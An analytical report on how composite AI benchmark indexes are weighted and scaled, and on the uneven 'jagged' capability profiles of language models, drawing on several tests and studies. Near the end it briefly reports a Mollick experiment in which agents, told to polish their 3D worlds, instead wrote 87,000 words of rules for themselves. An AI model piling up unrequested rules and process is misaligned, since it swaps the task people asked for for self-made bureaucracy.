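| Category, 25% each | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Long office projects (15%), business software (5%), professional documents (5%) |
| Coding | Changes to real software projects (15%), tasks in a command-line terminal (10%) |
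| Science | Research tasks in a terminal (15%), hard physics (10%) |
| General | Factual accuracy (10%), admitting ignorance (5%), hard academic questions (10%) |

The index mainly tests English text, while speech, images and other languages are measured separately. It therefore summarizes certain kinds of professional work, and a model could rank first without being able to process audio.

The weights and tests change often. GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, had the largest weight in June 2026, 20%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but it was no longer in the index by the end of October. One reason is that some tests become too easy. Another is that developers can train models on public questions, so the firm raised the share of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 60% in three updates. A test's weight in this index therefore reflects how much the firm trusts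 the test as well as how important the skill is.

These changes alter the scores even when the models stay the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in version 4.3 and 57 in version 5.0. The Decoder reported that the highest score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced three older tests. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the switch to version 5.0 widened the best model's lead over the best open weights model, meaning one that outsiders can download and run, from 3 points to 12. The firm counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open weights model, although its developer had not yet released the weights. Anyone comparing totals from different versions could mistake the effect of new tests for progress or decline in the models.

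How a test's score is scaled also affects the result. The test of office projects produces an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of language models, explains that the index subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A gain of 100 Elo points is worth 5 percentage points, the same as completing another 5% of the software changes. Dividing by 1,000 would double the effect of office work on the total without changing its official weight.

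The index also lets a strength in coding tests make up for a weakness in science tests, but some tests give no credit for a task if any required part fails. A software change must pass every essential check, and an answer about a document must meet every criterion.

In the test of business software, the ranking below first place depends on whether partly completed tasks count. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for the share of objectives a model completes, unless the model breaks a safety rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% this way, ahead of Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3. When a task counted only if the model met every objective, Astra's score fell to 41.6%, and the next two were Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The first ranking is more useful to an employer who can finish incomplete work by hand, and the second to one who wants to leave the work unattended.

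### When one number is enough

Artificial Analysis is confident that its index compares language models more usefully than any other single measure, while conceding that it may not suit every purpose. A total is practical for someone faced with a hundred models, and since models' abilities tend to rise together, most reasonable weights will put a much better model ahead of a much worse one. (The Epoch index relies on the same pattern.)

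A total is less useful for choosing among similar models. In version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Fable was better at office projects, while Astra was better at terminal tasks and cost less than half as much per task. People who favour a single score can reply that it was only meant to produce a shortlist, and that buyers should then look at the details.

But a shortlist can leave out the right model. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, made up of about 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general questions. A law firm that wants help with office work has little reason to mark the model down for its science score.

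*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition of general intelligence as a "multidimensional scorecard", with dimensions such as topics, tasks and languages, rather than a single yes-or-no verdict. A scorecard preserves the detail on each dimension, but regulators and people drafting contracts may need a yes or a no. They can get one from a profile by setting a minimum for each ability that matters.

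A single overall score is most misleading for judging whether a system is dangerous. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. Averaging its scores would offset the dangerous strength with harmless weaknesses, and using only its lowest score would ignore that strength. For this purpose, the highest scores in the dangerous domains matter most, whatever the system's overall level.

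### What real tasks could show

Some evidence favours the stricter rules when one task makes several demands at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on combinations of 36 requirements, such as using a certain number of words or avoiding a certain letter. With twelve requirements, the chance of meeting all of them was about one percentage point above the product of the separate success rates. If each rate were 90%, that product would be 28% (0.9¹²).

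In tasks like these, the geometric mean ranks systems correctly and the arithmetic mean may not. If one model meets each of two requirements 80% of the time and another meets them 100% and 62% of the time, the second has the higher average, 81% to 80%. But it meets both requirements only 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the first. The study covers requirements for a single piece of text, so it doesn't show that memory and vision combine in the same way.

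Ming Zhong and colleagues studied pairs of capabilities in *Law of the Weakest Link* (2024). According to an AI-written review that *GUIDE* (2025) reproduces, the weaker capability limited performance, and the study didn't go beyond pairs.

A direct test would compare systems with the same average but different lowest scores. Suppose one scores 60% in everything, and another scores 75% in most domains but zero in memory storage. Researchers could give both the same real jobs, some lasting an hour and others three weeks. If the two systems succeeded about equally often, the arithmetic mean would be a good summary. If the second kept failing, its weak memory would be a likely cause, and the researchers could check this by adding a memory system and repeating the jobs. They should also test it with ordinary notes, because if notes were enough to compensate, the weakness would matter less in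 practice than in the profile.

With data on enough systems, researchers could estimate Fourati's exponent instead of choosing it. They would find the value of p that best predicts success on half of the jobs, then test it on the other half. The best value would probably differ between types of work. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which should hardly matter when it answers a single letter but could ruin a project in which it has to remember what a client said two weeks earlier.

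## Why machine profiles are uneven, and whether the unevenness is shrinking

The rules for combining scores give GPT-5 different totals because its profile is uneven. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning great strengths alongside surprising weaknesses. They disagree about whether later machines will have more even profiles.

### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

Researchers noticed that machine abilities were uneven before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers needed relatively little computation for reasoning and far more for perception. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) recall this in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* and add that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, handled complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

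The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues with 758 management consultants. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), consultants who used a language model did much better on tasks that the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it could not. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that the consultants could not easily tell which tasks the model could handle, because the two kinds looked alike.

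In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence". By April 2025 Mollick was using the term "Jagged AGI" for models that were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that it often took an expert to find out where they worked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam*, a reliability test of easy questions, shows how much of this unevenness remained in November 2026. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three variants with different names, wording or layout. Eighteen models attempted every question six times. From these attempts, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

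The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% under this consistency rule. The rule magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind under the rule.

Astra nearly always gets a particular question right or nearly always gets it wrong. It errs on 2.2% of its answers, and if those errors were random, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it scored 92%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions that it answered correctly only sometimes.

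Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, often by one. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

Individual human testers, working without tools, solved only 91% of the original questions in the final set. The best models did better on a single try, even though the selection favoured people. The designers chose questions that some model had failed, and kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row, so it is unclear how they would do under the consistency rule.

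### A program that could solve only hard puzzles

A model may do badly at a task because its training data contains too few examples of it. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how this happens in a very small model. In the 15 puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the numbers are in order.

1. Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, one symbol for each tile moved, and a full stop when the puzzle was solved.
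2. An ordinary program solved a million random boards, which produced a million sentences.
3. A language model with the same basic design as ChatGPT learned from these sentences alone to predict the next symbol.
4. Bhatia gave the model 3,000 new random boards and let it complete the sentences. It solved 2,998 of them.

The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence gave no sign of the errors.

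The model failed because it was trained on random boards. Only about one in three million of these can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the training set probably didn't include a single easy board. The model had trained on the last move of a solution a million times, but always after a long series of other moves rather than straight after the starting board.

People learn the easy cases first, so when a person fails at one, we assume they can't do the hard ones. But a language model may fail at an easy case because that case is rare. Some errors in *Humanity's First Exam* look similar. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a detail the designers had changed, and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

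But commercial models learn from far more varied data than Bhatia's, and it is easy to blame missing data once a model has failed. A developer can test this explanation by adding the missing examples and checking whether the failure disappears. For the puzzle, those examples would be boards a few moves from the solution.

### Abilities that leave few traces

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) extends this explanation to whole abilities. A text usually records the result of someone's thinking but not the process. An engineer who abandons a bad plan halfway will probably publish only the good one, so a model trained on the publication gets no example of the change of mind. The "dark matter" is the set of brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy, learning throughout life and understanding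 emotions.

Mineault and colleagues asked three models from late 2025 to write a web page for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote good code for displaying the board and dragging the pieces, but often set up invalid positions. In another session, Claude Code kept making the same kind of mistake after feedback, even though it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions.

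Developers may not notice such gaps. Mineault and colleagues found 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of three leading models, and only two clearly tested the neglected abilities.

Their other evidence concerns long tasks. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it would have an 80% chance of success on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For GPT-4 and later models, the fraction is about a fifth, and for people it is 1/25. So if all three completed one-hour tasks 80% of the time, the hypothetical model would complete half of its three-hour tasks, current models half of their five-hour tasks, and people half of their 25-hour tasks. Mineault and colleagues think people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer because people notice their mistakes and recover from them. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task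 that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the fraction hardly changed.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the human data may mix experts who can do nearly every task with novices who can do few. The success rate of such a group will fall slowly as tasks get longer, even if nobody in it is good at recovering from mistakes.

The theory also fits some newer evidence badly. Mineault and colleagues count visual perception among the abilities that AI has mastered, but most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are visual. They count switching strategy among the missing abilities and cite the ARC puzzles as proof, but the best models now solve nearly all of those puzzles. They propose training models on eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain recordings, and accept that ordinary AI research may remove the unevenness before this has much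 effect.

### Training on what can be scored

According to the notes *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy thinks machine profiles are uneven because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, and so concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. Chance also plays a part. Karpathy attributes the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 largely to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data, although it had looked like an effect of the model's size.

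Recent tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fit this account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models continue to improve exponentially at tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own report on the tests, adds that the abilities AI research requires are becoming harder to measure as they improve. However, the two weak results don't show whether models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

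Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, state the argument mathematically. Each training step changes the model slightly and improves some abilities more than others. If most of the change keeps going to a few abilities, the gains will be uneven, unless the abilities have so much in common that training one also improves the others. Shu and Wei predict that a larger model with the same narrow training goal will get better at most things but remain uneven.

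Their proof assumes that an ability improves roughly in proportion to its share of the training, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also measure the spread of the gains, not of the resulting levels. If training improved only the weakest ability, the gains would be very uneven but the profile would become flatter.

Difficulty of scoring also can't explain why models miscount mugs, since the answer is as easy to check as a sum. They may instead miscount because they have learned from checkable problems to reason in words, which helps little if they have misperceived the picture. When researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

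### People as the measure

Some of the unevenness comes from comparing machines with people. Morris and colleagues call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, however uneven that pattern is. Human eyesight evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while written arithmetic is only a few thousand years old. People therefore find seeing effortless and long multiplication hard, but the same tasks need not be easy or hard for a machine.

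In *Humanity's First Exam*, the question categories ranked by accuracy in nearly opposite orders for people and models, so an exam made up of questions that are easy for models would make people's abilities look uneven. On the full pool of 315 candidate questions, people were most accurate on the visual ones (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical and symbolic ones (76%). The models scored 83% and 98% on those two categories in the final set. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. When one question asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

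Comparing models with people explains why the pattern seems strange to us, but an employer who needs the mugs counted still has a problem. It also doesn't explain why a model fails one of four nearly identical questions, which is uneven by any standard. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

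### Closing gaps or moving ones

*On Jaggedness* (2026) observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this tends to go with their general view of its abilities. Both groups can be right about a single model, so the better evidence is how the distance between best and worst changes. *Humanity's First Exam* gives consistency scores for successive models on the same questions:

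| Model | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.6% | 48.5% | 34.6% | 29.2% | 40.4 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.8% | 69.6% | 46.4% | 42.0% | 34.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% | 51.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 points |
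| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% | 9.4 points |

The gap shrank in all three pairs, which is good evidence that old weaknesses are disappearing. Results on other tests support this too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index, which concluded in 2026 that leading models equal or exceed people at PhD-level science questions, competition mathematics, and reasoning that combines text with images.

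However, the gap in percentage points has to shrink as scores approach 100%. GPT-6 Astra failed 3.5 times as often in vision as in mathematics (26.1% against 7.5%). GPT-6.2 Astra failed almost six times as often (9.8% against 1.7%), so by that measure the newer model is more uneven. The second ratio is very rough, because 1.7% of the 40 mathematical families is less than one family.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the gaps have moved. He considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and thinks its remaining weaknesses are mainly in taste and judgment, not simple errors. For example, he asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless,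 and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable also explained the rhythm of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them. It corrected each fault within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but caught none of them on its own.

Another of Mollick's experiments went wrong in a similar way. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a group of agents under Fable built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. When Mollick then told them to stop adding worlds and polish the existing ones, they set up a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

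These are one user's impressions, and the claim about simple errors goes too far, since Fable 5.2 still gave wrong answers in about 6% of its attempts at *Humanity's First Exam*. Still, the change since Mollick's 2025 description is plausible, because people can find a wrong fact by checking it but have to read a website to tell that it is dull.

Models may also perform worse in companies than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time with figures from inside two companies. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure, reported in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference may come from the method, because Naam derives the task lengths from a general capability index. If most of it is real, models are much better at tidy tasks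 than at messy ones, and a profile based only on tidy tasks would miss that difference.

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was bad at. Even if the unevenness did shrink, the change might not feel gradual to users. Mollick argues in *The Shape of AI* (2025) that one step an AI can't do may keep it from completing a whole job, so fixing that step can suddenly make many jobs possible.

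### How to tell whether the spread is shrinking

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. They limit each result to between -3 and 3 so that one extreme strength doesn't dominate. The index is the standard deviation of these results, so a model that is equally far above the human average on every task gets zero.

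The worked example has only two tasks, a mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in the competition and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 above in the competition and 0.47 above on the puzzles, so its index was lower, at 0.91. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 in the competition, so it had almost no room to improve except on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both tests would get an index of about 0.47, however well or badly it did on other tasks.

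A test that is too easy can even hide growing unevenness. Here is an invented model that improves at everything, with each ability on an open-ended scale of difficulty:

| | Mathematics | Writing | Picture puzzles | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| New version | 9 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| New version, on tests that stop at level 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The profile has risen in every domain and become three times as uneven, but someone using the easy tests would conclude that the unevenness had halved. Capping the human-relative scores, as the index does, can also make a profile seem to be getting more even when it is getting less so.

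Replacing old tests can create the opposite illusion, that models are not overcoming their weaknesses. Krakauer found that the best score on every major benchmark rose between 2020 and 2025, so the set of tests still hard enough to be useful keeps changing. *Humanity's First Exam* selected questions because current models failed them. If replacement tests are chosen this way, every new edition will reveal weaknesses, even if all the old ones have gone.

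Fixed tasks avoid this second problem. In 2024 Mollick, quoted by Willison, recommended keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can't quite do and trying each new model on them. Such a list can show when a gap closes but not whether another has opened, since it contains only tasks that earlier models failed.

Researchers could therefore use two sets of tasks. One would stay the same for years and include problems well beyond current models. For the other, they would regularly draw new tasks at random from a broad list of things people do, without first checking which ones models fail. They would give both sets to people and to every new model, several times each. The spread will fall in both sets if the gaps are closing, but only in the fixed set, which developers have had years to work on, if the gaps are just moving. Tasks such as Auden's course would need scores from readers who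 don't know whether a person or a machine made the website.
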